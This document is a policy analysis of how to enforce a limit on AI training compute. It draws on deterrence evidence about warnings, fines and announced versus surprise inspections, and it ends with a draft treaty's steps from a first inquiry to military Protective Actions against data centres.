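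1. Its reported total reaches 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the regulator sends an alert asking for an itemised count and a list of the training still to come.
2. The developer's reply mentions the teacher model and the failed run, which it had left out. The regulator believes that both count, which makes the total 1.29 × 10^25, and orders the developer to stop and keep its checkpoints.
3. A prompt hearing, which US due process would require in any case, decides what counts.
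4. If the regulator was wrong, the run resumes from the last checkpoint. If it was right but the published rule was unclear, the run stays halted and the developer pays no fine. If the rule was clear, the developer pays for the excess. At $500 million for each 10^25 FLOP, that is $145 million.

A developer that breaks a clear rule still has to pay a penalty, even for a first breach, so the penalty stays in the deterrence formula. An honest developer can explain itself after the alert and again at the hearing, while a developer that hides its chips gets no alert.

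Under this procedure, an innocent developer still bears the cost of a mistaken halt, but legislators could make the regulator pay it. Idling 10,000 H100s for five days would cost about $2.4 million, which a national regulator could afford occasionally. Having to pay would also give officials a reason to check their figures before issuing an order.

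## Evidence on penalties with and without a prior warning

A regulator could compare warnings with penalties most directly by randomly warning or fining companies that had just broken the same rule for the first time, then recording which of them broke it again. Nobody appears to have run such a trial. Researchers have instead studied paper mills, factories, taxpayers, people on probation and parents who collect their children late. The authorities in those studies usually combined warnings with penalties, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

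### Certainty, severity and celerity

Criminologists distinguish between a punishment's certainty (how likely it is), severity (how heavy it is) and celerity (how quickly it follows the offence). *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review of the evidence, found that extra or better-placed police consistently deter crime, whereas lengthening an already long prison sentence has at most a modest effect.

A later chapter by Nagin, also called *Deterrence*, discusses five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Three of them found no deterrent effect:

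- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, made no apparent difference.
- Young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes once they turned 18 and faced adult punishment.
- Young men in a national survey put their risk of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they counted as adults, but there was no convincing sign that they behaved differently.

California's "three strikes" law had a moderate deterrent effect. People one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than comparable people two convictions away.

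The fifth study was a randomised trial among people who owed court fines. The imminent threat of jail gave them a powerful incentive to pay, even if the jail term would have been short. This is good evidence that a last warning can work when punishment is almost certain. But unlike paying an overdue fine, stopping an over-limit training run does not fully correct the breach.

The superintelligence bill's maximum prison term is 20 years, twice that of *The FRONTIER Act*. On Nagin's evidence, the extra ten years would probably deter few more people. But none of the five studies covered company executives, who may respond differently because they have more to lose.

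Nagin also refines the usual claim that certainty of punishment matters most, arguing that people respond mainly to the chance of being caught, which is only the first of several steps towards punishment. Suppose a regulator detects half of all over-limit runs, can prove the breach in 80 per cent of those cases, and wins in court in 90 per cent of the cases it can prove. The chance of a penalty is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36 per cent. A law that excuses the first breach reduces the chance of a penalty for that breach to zero, although the chance of being caught is still 50 per cent.

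An arrest may damage a person's social and economic standing regardless of the sentence, and a public warning might likewise lose a developer customers or investors. A public warning would therefore probably deter more than a private one, but we cannot tell from Nagin's evidence how much more.

The evidence on celerity, or how quickly punishment follows an offence, is thinner. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks it behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious. He writes that researchers have paid far less attention to celerity, partly because it is hard to measure, and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory. Someone facing jail may want to get the sentence over with, whereas anyone facing a fine would rather pay later.

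If a company discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, a $1 billion fine due in two years is equivalent to about $826 million today. Legislators could cancel the benefit of delay by charging interest. Speed matters much more for a stop order, which prevents the developer from finishing the model whether or not it fears punishment.

### A warning hearing, then jail for the first breach

The best-known test of quick and predictable punishment is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). It began on Oahu in 2004 with 35 people on probation and grew to more than 1,500, about two thirds of whom used methamphetamine. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) evaluated it in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*.

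Under HOPE, a judge first warned each person in open court that every violation would have consequences. Participants then called a hotline to find out whether they had to take a drug test, and they were tested about six times a month. Those who failed a test usually had a hearing within 72 hours and spent a few days in jail, even for a first violation. Further violations brought longer terms. People on ordinary probation took about one test a month and knew the date in advance. They often went unpunished for a long time before a judge sent them to prison for months or even years.

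The pilot programme enrolled people who often broke the rules. Their rate of failed drug tests fell by more than 80 per cent over the first three months and then halved. Police arrested them less than half as often as similar offenders on ordinary probation. A randomised trial with a broader group had very similar results. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reports that judges in that trial sentenced HOPE participants to 138 days of incarceration, compared with 267 days for the other group.

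Judges initially gave jail terms of different lengths for a first violation. The longer terms worked no better, which fits Nagin's view that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

In the HOPE pilot, 48 per cent of participants broke the rules at least once in their first year, 32 per cent at least twice and 22 per cent at least three times. About a third of those punished for a first violation therefore did not commit a second that year. If HOPE had excused first violations, almost half the participants would have broken the rules once without consequence, even if the leniency had not led anyone else to break them.

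HOPE warned participants before any violation and then punished even the first one. Under a compute limit, the equivalent would be a hearing where the regulator explained the limit, the counting rules and the penalties to a developer's executives before approving their first large run. The regulator would then penalise a first breach without further warning. The Hawaiian results are encouraging for this approach, but they do not show how much the hearing contributed, because HOPE participants also took more tests and were punished more reliably.

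### The trial that did not reproduce the gains

Attempts to repeat HOPE elsewhere have had disappointing results. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports on a randomised trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The trial placed 743 people in HOPE and 761 on ordinary probation, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes.

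Arrests were largely similar in the two groups, except that HOPE participants had fewer drug-related arrests at one site. HOPE participants lost their probation sooner at two sites and later at one. The trial's final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), also found significantly higher costs under HOPE.

One result was more favourable to HOPE. Among the 149 participants who took a saliva test for drugs after 12 months, those in HOPE were less likely to test positive. Yet officials recorded more violations in the HOPE group overall, perhaps because they checked its members more often. A compute regulator that installs meters should expect a similar rise in recorded breaches in the first year, which might mean only that it had started to detect them.

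Poor implementation does not fully explain the disappointing results. The researchers scored each site on eleven features of the programme, such as the warning hearing and the certainty of punishment, and every site met a 60 per cent standard on at least nine. Lattimore and colleagues also cite a trial in Delaware that found no benefit and a 76-month follow-up in Hawaii that found smaller effects than the original study.

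These later trials make HOPE a poor basis for claiming that punishing every first breach works better than ordinary enforcement. They are also weak evidence that such punishment would fail with companies, because a developer can halt a training run whenever its managers decide to, while someone addicted to a drug may be unable to stop using it. People on ordinary probation also faced punishment, so the trials compared two ways of punishing people and did not test a system that only warned them.

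### Fines and formal notices at paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) separates the effect of fines from the effect of official notices. It studies 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States. The mills reported their water pollution every month, and 23 regulatory authorities supervised them. The main analysis uses 32,953 monthly observations from 1990 to 1996.

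In an average month, just over two per cent of the mills were in violation. After an authority fined one mill, the statewide violation rate over the next year was about two thirds lower than it would otherwise have been. In a state with ten mills, that would mean roughly 0.8 violations a year instead of 2.4.

Most of the reduction in violations came from mills that had not been fined. They seem to have learned from the fine that the authority was willing to punish violations. This change in the authority's reputation reduced violations by about 64 per cent, or 67 per cent when the additional effect on the fined mill is included. In the second year, the reputation effect reduced violations by about 27 per cent.

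Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from formal measures without a fine. The most common of these were administrative orders, notices of noncompliance and consent orders. The notices are the closest thing in the study to a formal warning. Shimshack and Ward looked for effects on other mills and over two years, so they might have expected to detect an effect if the notices worked by signalling a later fine. They did not test informal warnings such as telephone calls.

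Violations depended much less on the size of a fine than on whether there was one. A fine that was one per cent larger reduced violations by a further 0.11 per cent. If that relationship held for large changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by only about seven per cent.

Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the best reason to doubt that warning letters are enough. But it was not a randomised trial. An authority that starts fining companies may also be getting tougher in other ways, so the fines may account for only part of the improvement.

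The mills also reported the data themselves. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present, so misreporting probably did not distort the results much. But a developer that hides a forbidden run would not report it at all, so fines could reduce hidden breaches much less than they reduced the violations that mills declared.

### Mild first penalties and heavy later ones

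The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air-pollution rules in a way that resembles Harrington's model. It treats most first violations mildly, but it can classify a plant with repeated or serious violations as a "high-priority violator". The plant then faces more inspections and higher fines until it corrects every outstanding violation.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the value of this approach. The working-paper version (2018, revised 2019) describes the data, which cover 107,705 industrial plants from the start of 2007 to late 2013.

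| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

The averages are low because most plants paid nothing in a given quarter. Even among high-priority violators, only about 12 per cent did.

The economists used plants' decisions about when to invest in pollution control to estimate how strongly their owners wanted to avoid fines and other enforcement measures. They then simulated charging regular and high-priority violators the same fines. With total fines unchanged, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent. To keep the damage unchanged, the EPA would have to collect 519 per cent more in fines. Under the existing system, a plant that has already violated the rules has a strong reason to fix its equipment, because another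 violation could bring much heavier fines.

These figures are the best evidence here for being lenient at first. But they come from a model, and nobody has observed what plants would do if the EPA abolished the escalation. Another limitation is that leniency is valuable in the model largely because regulators are reluctant to impose large fines.

Another simulation in the working paper removes that reluctance. If plants were fined the full cost of their extra pollution from the first violation onwards, average fines would be about 182 times higher and pollution damage would be 13 per cent lower. That trade-off may not be worthwhile for an air-pollution regulator, which could face a political backlash if it drove plants out of business. It looks better under a compute limit if, as the limit's supporters believe, a single breach could be catastrophic.

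The model also suggests that an official label can hurt a company even without a fine. In its simpler version, high-priority status cost a plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, perhaps because it damaged the plant's reputation. This seems to contradict the finding that formal notices had no effect on paper mills. The reason may be that a high-priority plant faces close oversight and deadlines until it corrects its violations, whereas a notice need not lead to further action. A compute regulator could make its warnings more effective by automatically inspecting developers more often after they receive one.

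Blundell and colleagues studied a mixture of inspections, fines and public pressure, and wider research on corporate crime also favours mixtures. *What Works?*, a 2016 systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, pooled the available studies and found the clearest deterrent effects where authorities combined several measures. It found weak or inconsistent evidence for relying on new laws or punishment alone. Regular inspections combined with advice to the industry also looked promising. The review supports using both advice and penalties, but it does not establish whether a company's first breach should bring a warning or a fine.

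### Letters to taxpayers

Tax authorities have tested written warnings more rigorously than most regulators have, because they can send letters to randomly chosen people and compare the returns. They usually tell recipients that an audit is likely, without promising to excuse anyone the audit catches. The letters therefore resemble an alert before the limit more than a cure period after a breach.

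In 1995, about 1,700 taxpayers in Minnesota received a letter saying that the state would closely examine their next returns. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian reported the results in 2001 in *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit*. Relative to a group that received no letter, people on low and middle incomes increased their tax payments, especially if they had good opportunities to evade tax, but reported tax fell sharply among people on high incomes.

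The economists suggested that rich taxpayers may treat a return as the opening offer in a negotiation with the auditor. This is one surprising result from one state, but it is relevant to AI companies, which can afford excellent lawyers. A developer alerted at 80 per cent of the limit might respond by finding reasons why its synthetic data and its teacher model should not count.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Henrik Kleven and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish trial that comes somewhat closer to comparing a warning with actual enforcement. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the others. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected taxpayers from both halves.

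Both the earlier audits and the letters increased self-reported income. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax authority, because people had hardly been evading tax on it. In *No Taxation without Information* (2015), Dina Pomeranz found a similar pattern among Chilean companies, where announcing extra checks had less effect on transactions that already left a paper trail.

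For a compute regulator, the equivalent of the paper trail in the tax trials is trustworthy meter readings and cloud companies' usage records. If the pattern carries over, letters would have the most effect on activity the regulator could not otherwise see, such as the use of undeclared chips. They would have little effect at a well-monitored site, where developers would already expect the regulator to notice a breach. The regulator can send a general letter to everyone who might own undeclared chips without revealing whom it suspects. A letter to a single suspected site would alert it, and the tax trials did not measure how much evidence people destroyed after a warning.

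### Fines that people treat as prices

A penalty can also make people less reluctant to break a rule. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels for each child whose parents arrived more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

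Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled. When those centres abolished the fine after twelve weeks, the number stayed high. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher and now regarded the extra time as a service they were buying. Another is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was cheap.

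Both explanations could apply to a compute limit. A developer may hesitate to exceed the limit if it thinks doing so is shameful or politically dangerous. But if the law charges $500 million for each 10^25 FLOP above the limit, a developer can include the charge in the run's budget. A developer that expected to gain $5 billion from an extra 2 × 10^25 FLOP would pay $1 billion and still be $4 billion better off before its other costs.

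A legislator can keep developers from treating the fine as a fee for exceeding the limit by also making them surrender the model. The fine then punishes the attempt. A developer that made an honest mistake could still return to an earlier checkpoint.

The day-care study is mainly a reason to avoid small fixed penalties, which would be worse than no penalty if they replaced a developer's uncertainty about the consequences with a price it could easily afford. The fine in the study was less than one per cent of the monthly fee, and no larger fine was tested. The result therefore does not show that penalties generally backfire, and fines greatly reduced violations at the paper mills. The study also did not compare the fine with a formal warning, because parents at the other four centres received neither.

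### A few rich developers and one decisive breach

Most of these studies measured how often people or companies broke a rule. Even a much lower rate may not be enough under a compute limit.

Suppose ten developers can break a compute limit, and each has a five per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks it within ten years is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent. If penalties reduced violations by two thirds, as fines did at the mills, each developer's yearly risk would fall to about 1.7 per cent. The chance of at least one breach in ten years would still be 81 per cent.

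HOPE's pilot reduced failed drug tests by about 90 per cent. An equally large effect on the ten developers would still leave a 39 per cent chance of a breach within ten years. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, penalties would have to prevent about 98 per cent of breaches. The five per cent starting risk is invented, but for any similar risk the regulator would also need ways to stop runs that penalties did not deter.

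The sums involved are also far larger than in any of these studies. In Blundell and colleagues' working paper, an investment in pollution control was as costly to most plants as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. A developer that expects to gain $5 billion from a forbidden run has more than 10,000 times as much at stake. The small effect of larger fines at the mills is therefore a poor guide to how large a developer's fine should be. Nagin stresses that even a punishment that is certain to follow deters people only if it is unpleasant enough to matter to them, and a fine of a few million dollars might not matter to such a developer.

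AI developers also plan their decisions more carefully than most people on probation. Hawken and Kleiman argue that HOPE suits reckless and impulsive people, who respond more to a mild immediate punishment than to a severe one that is distant and unlikely. A company may spend months preparing a large run and has lawyers available to estimate the risk, so a heavy penalty two years away could well influence its decision.

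The mills' strong response to a single fine in their state suggests that many had underestimated the risk of being fined. An AI developer might likewise underestimate the risk of punishment by a new agency that had never punished anybody, even if the law set severe penalties. A personal warning before the first large run could correct that impression, but only if the developer believed it.

HOPE started with 35 people and expanded slowly because it could keep its promise to punish every violation only while violations were few. A compute regulator responsible for about a dozen large developers could investigate every suspected breach from its first day. A low limit would make this harder because it would cover more developers.

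With so few developers, each would have little opportunity to learn from the others' punishments. A mill could improve its own equipment after seeing an authority fine its neighbour. If the first serious breach of a compute limit produced a catastrophic model, other developers would learn from the punishment too late. A regulator could try to establish its reputation earlier by promptly fining developers that failed to register chips or declare runs.

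That would mean less patience with minor violations than under a cooperative approach. Shimshack and Ward excluded fines for paperwork errors, so their results do not show that such fines would make developers respect the compute limit. Still, it is reasonable to guess that a developer would take the threat of a billion-dollar penalty more seriously from a regulator that had already collected smaller ones.

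## Evidence on announced and unannounced inspections

A penalty deters a developer only if the developer expects somebody to notice the breach. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, to leave no time for preparation, or announce where they will inspect, to encourage compliance there. Economists have shown that either approach can work better, depending on the penalty and on what the inspected party stands to gain from a breach. Most field studies have instead tested whether inspections change behaviour at all.

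### When an announcement beats surprise

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to work out how much teachers should reveal about an exam. Teachers should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what the exam will cover. If it could cover anything, these students may decide that no realistic amount of study would help, and so not study at all.

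The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose ten data centres must keep complete training logs, and each would gain $2 million a month by leaving them incomplete. The regulator can check two sites a month. A site it catches keeps the gain but pays a fine.

If a regulator secretly picks two of ten sites to check and the fine is $5 million, each site that breaks the rule has a 20 per cent chance of being fined. The expected fine is $1 million, which is less than each site gains by breaking the rule, so all ten break it. If the regulator announces which two sites it will check, those two obey because the $5 million fine is more than they would gain, and the other eight break the rule.

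With a fine of $15 million, the expected fine under secrecy rises to $3 million and all ten sites obey. Announcing the inspections would now do harm, because the eight sites not due for inspection would break the rule. Secrecy becomes the better choice once the fine exceeds $10 million, because a 20 per cent chance of paying it then outweighs the gain from breaking the rule.

A developer could gain far more from a forbidden training run than from keeping incomplete logs. The developer in the earlier deterrence example stood to gain $5 billion. If it had a 20 per cent chance of being stopped, the penalty would have to be about $19.5 billion to deter it. Many developers couldn't pay that, so occasional surprise checks wouldn't deter them. The regulator would do better to watch some sites so closely that a breach there would almost certainly fail.

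Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, reach a similar conclusion about policing. They imagine 100 citizens, half of whom would never commit a crime. The other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but cannot tell the two kinds apart. If they choose at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so 50 people commit crimes.

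Suppose that half the citizens have brown eyes, that eye colour has nothing to do with crime, and that the police announce they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. Then no brown-eyed people commit crimes but about 25 blue-eyed people do, so crime falls by half with the same number of checks.

Such a crackdown doesn't always help. If the first few checks deter many people and each further check deters fewer, the police should spread their checks evenly. If light monitoring deters almost no one and heavy monitoring deters many, they should concentrate their checks. The best plan never needs more than two levels of monitoring. Eeckhout and colleagues also show that leaving the second group unchecked, as Lazear's version does, is usually a mistake.

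Two assumptions in this example limit how far it applies to compute regulation. First, people can't change their eye colour, but a developer with several data centres could move its training to one that the regulator had said it would ignore. Second, the police want as few crimes as possible, so 25 are better than 50. If a single forbidden training run could be catastrophic, a plan that openly leaves half the sites unchecked is hard to accept.

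The announcement in these models also comes before the offence, so people know they will be watched while they decide whether to commit it. But a letter announcing that inspectors will arrive on Tuesday to examine last month's records can't prevent a breach that has already happened, and may help the developer hide it.

### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on police records of radar checks on about 6.5 million vehicles in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced some checks in newspapers, on the radio and online. An announcement named a section of highway and a six-hour period, but not the direction or the exact spot. Officers hid the radar machine and usually ran it for about three hours.

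A driver on an announced section of the A14 highway had roughly a 24 per cent chance of being monitored, compared with less than 2 per cent at other times. The table gives the range of estimates for each road, which vary with how the economists adjusted for traffic, holidays and other factors.

| Highway | Vehicles speeding without an announcement | Reduction in speeding on announced sections |
|---|---|---|
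| A10 | about 3% | 5.0 to 15.5% |
| A14 | about 5% | 8.0 to 18.7% |
| R4 | about 4% | 1.9 to 8.6% |

These are modest effects for such a large increase in monitoring. On the A14, even by the highest estimate, four out of five drivers who would otherwise have sped still did. On the R4, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero after the economists controlled for the other influences.

The study compares heavy monitoring that drivers knew about with light monitoring that they didn't know about. It is evidence that an announced increase in monitoring deters some people, but it can't show whether the same hours of radar would have deterred more people if the police had kept the schedule secret.

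The police also avoided leaving the other roads completely unchecked. They had two radar machines, so when they announced a check they could keep one for an unannounced check elsewhere. After their annual budget, measured in tickets, rose from about 34,000 in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002, they announced checks about five times as often, at roughly the same intensity. A compute regulator with a growing budget could similarly bring more sites under full monitoring before adding inspectors at sites it already watches closely.

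### Random visits to workplaces and factories

California's workplace-safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which allows a fair comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no harm to sales, employment or wages.

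A later, much larger trial by the same researchers found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 unusually dangerous US workplaces, which the federal agency had entered in an inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that workplaces selected by the lottery had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work in the year of the inspection and the next three years. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

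The effect may have been somewhat larger than 3 per cent, because inspectors visited only about 80 per cent of the selected workplaces and later visited 24 per cent of the others, which made the two groups more alike. Arnold Ventures estimates that each inspection prevents 0.8 injuries, at a cost of about $3,400. That is good value if the effect is real, but the change in behaviour is small.

Neither study measures the effect of surprise. American safety inspectors normally arrive without notice, so both studies compared a surprise visit with no visit at all. An announced visit might have prevented just as many injuries if managers had repaired their machines beforehand and kept them that way. Advance notice could matter more for compute limits, because a developer can pause a training run for a visit and resume it the same evening, while a guard on a machine keeps protecting workers after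 the inspector leaves.

Inspections can also fail because they go to the wrong places. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random, and compliance improved only slightly.

The visits the regulator chose found more of the worst polluters than the random visits did. When it used its own judgement, the regulator visited half the factories less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, a targeted inspection reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about individual factories. Better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

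This result concerns how a regulator chooses sites, and either kind of inspection could come with or without notice. It is still a reason not to equate surprise with effectiveness, because doubling the number of visits achieved little when most of them went to factories that were not causing the worst pollution.

### Clean air every sixth day

The clearest evidence that people exploit a known schedule comes from American air-pollution monitoring. Many official monitors measured particulates (small particles in the air) only one day in six to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution on the other five days.

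Some pollution monitors run only every sixth day, and satellite data showed 1.6 per cent less particulate pollution around them on those days. The gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but weekends cannot explain it because a six-day cycle falls on a different day each week. The gap disappeared when the authorities retired a monitor, and there was none around sites that measured pollution every day.

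The gap was larger than average, at more than 7 per cent, when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been clean. People apparently made the effort mainly when a bad reading could bring a penalty. A compute regulator would face the equivalent danger from a developer whose running total is close to the limit.

Local governments may have helped lower pollution on days when the monitors were running. A county that exceeded the limit faced stricter rules and could lose federal highway money, so local officials had a reason to want clean readings. Zou found that governments in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue a public appeal to reduce pollution.

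Measuring every day would have left no unmonitored days to exploit. Zou cites annual costs per site of about $41,000 for daily measurement and $21,000 for measurement one day in six, so six times as many readings cost only about twice as much. A secret schedule would presumably have been cheaper than daily measurement, but Zou did not study one, and it would have left five days in six without readings.

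### When inspectors arrive at a hospital

People can still change their behaviour once unannounced inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined inspections that lasted several days. It compared older patients admitted during the inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

Patients admitted during an inspection week had a 30-day death rate of 7.03 per cent, compared with 7.21 per cent for those admitted in the surrounding weeks. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The difference disappeared after the inspectors left, so staff seem to have been more careful only during the inspection.

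The study has no announced inspections for comparison, but it suggests that even surprise inspectors soon see a place at its best, and that their first hours may be the most informative. A developer could halt a training run within minutes of learning that inspectors had arrived, so the inspectors would need to read the meters and secure the chips' records before interviewing anyone.

In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors scored each hospital on 113 indicators of quality and safety. The researchers had expected the unannounced inspections to expose more failures, but found no statistically significant difference.

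The trial included only 23 hospitals, so it could have missed a small effect. Notice may also have helped the hospitals little because inspectors were checking things like procedures and staff training, which a hospital cannot change in the few weeks before a visit. A developer that needs only to pause a computer program would benefit more from notice, so the Danish result is a weak argument for announcing visits to data centres. It does suggest that inspectors do not need surprise to check things that change slowly, such as the number of chips in a large building.

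### Monitors that stop at the wrong moment

Continuous monitoring removes the problem of a known schedule only if the operator can't choose when the monitor stops recording. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for air-pollution monitors that tended to stop on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One suspicious monitor in Jersey City took readings 33 per cent less often on those days. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

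The pattern is suspicious but does not prove that anyone deliberately switched off a particular monitor. A compute regulator would face the same difficulty, because a power meter that fails for an afternoon may just be broken.

Under the US Acid Rain Program, if too much of a power plant's data is missing, the programme fills the gaps with the highest reading from the recent past, as Zou explained in an interview on Resources Radio. The plant therefore gains nothing by hiding a day of high emissions, and very few readings go missing.

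A compute law could copy the rule, but the regulator should assume that every chip was training at its full rated speed during the gap, rather than use the highest recent reading. That reading would be too lenient for a developer that had been running only inference before the gap, since its recorded training compute would be zero. For a site with 10,000 H100s, a three-hour gap would then count as about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 11 per cent of a 10^24 limit or about 1 per cent of a 10^25 limit.

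An operator whose meter fails by accident could lose part of its allowance this way, so it should be able to correct the figure with other trustworthy evidence, such as readings from a second meter, which also gives it a good reason to install one.

### Surprise and continuous monitoring of training runs

How much a surprise visit adds depends on how long the run lasts and what evidence it leaves. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 2.9 days to reach 10^24. The table shows the chance that at least one visit in a 30-day month falls during such a run, assuming that inspectors can recognise training as soon as they arrive and that the run leaves no lasting evidence.

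| Visits in the month | Run of 29 days | Run of 2.9 days |
|---|---|---|
| One announced visit | none, if the developer pauses the run | none, if the developer avoids that day |
| One surprise visit | 97% | 10% |
| Four surprise visits at random times | over 99% | 33% |

A developer willing to cheat can easily work around one announced visit by saving a checkpoint, running inference while the inspectors are there, and finishing the model a day late. A single surprise visit would probably catch a long training run, which supports surprise visits wherever inspectors have to rely on what they see on the day.

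Inspectors would usually miss the shorter run. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching it, the regulator would need about 23 surprise visits a month. It would be simpler to station an inspector at the site permanently or install a power meter than to make that many visits, and neither method depends on choosing the right day.

Advance notice also matters less when evidence of a training run lasts. If each chip keeps tamper-proof records for 30 days, as in Shavit's example, inspectors can discover a 2.9-day run after it has ended. They could announce a monthly visit, because pausing the run would not erase the records. But the visit might come weeks after the developer had finished the model, too late to order the run stopped.

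At a declared site with reliable logs and meters, surprise inspections therefore add fairly little to detecting a long run. They are still useful for checking the equipment. An operator that has rerouted a power cable around the meter, or borrowed chips from another site to make the count match, could put everything back before an announced visit. A few unannounced checks a year would make that risky. Zou's findings suggest making them more frequent when a developer's total approaches the limit, because the pollution gaps were also largest near the limit.

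None of this helps at an undeclared site, where a surprise visit may be the regulator's only chance to see what the chips are doing. The Danish trial offers little reassurance about such sites, because the authorities knew about every hospital in it and each hospital could expect to be inspected eventually.

Inspectors who arrive unannounced still need to know where to look. Suppose 20,000 buildings could contain a hidden cluster and the regulator can visit 200 of them a year. If it chooses at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular cluster that year. If electricity records and satellite images narrow the list to 1,000 buildings and the cluster is among them, the chance rises to 20 per cent.

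Duflo and colleagues' results support working on that list before hiring more inspectors, although the regulator knew about all the factories they studied, and hidden data centres would be harder to rank. Random selection still makes sense inside a large declared site, where the chips look alike and nobody has reason to suspect one more than another. A regulator could also choose a few of the buildings it visits at random, partly to find out what its list is missing.

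## Warning and surprise in enforcement between states

A regulator that suspects a violation at a data centre in its own country can get a warrant and, if necessary, bring the police. If the data centre belongs to a foreign government, or to a company that government protects, no higher authority can force entry. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes that both governments have agreed to submit to it, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. Other countries can ask for an inspection, restrict trade, stop selling chips or try to disable the site themselves.

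Acting without warning is also more dangerous. A company can challenge a mistaken stop order in court, but a government whose data centre suddenly fails may think a war has started. The danger is greatest when the chips also do military work. Scher and colleagues expect that some armed forces and intelligence agencies will own clusters large enough to need monitoring, even if they use them for purposes unrelated to frontier AI.

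### From a question to a military strike

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, is unusually explicit about what governments may do to enforce it. The steps from suspicion to force are:

1. A government tells the suspected country of its concern and informs the treaty's Executive Council. The country must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
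2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can gather documents, hold closed technical meetings or order a challenge inspection. A government with credible information can also request an inspection straight away.
3. The suspected country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
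5. Protective Actions include sabotaging a training run over a network, seizing chips and bombing a data centre.

Governments should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but they may skip these if time is short. A single government may take a Protective Action without the Council's approval if it has credible evidence that forbidden work is under way or about to start. It must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, either when it acts or as soon as security permits. The target therefore knows the rule and the possible consequences in advance, but may get no notice of the attack.

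The treaty's members would promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but countries outside the treaty, which could also be targets, would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran responded by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. That is one case, and Iran had never agreed to such strikes, but a nuclear power might well retaliate if another country bombed its data centre, even if it had promised not to.

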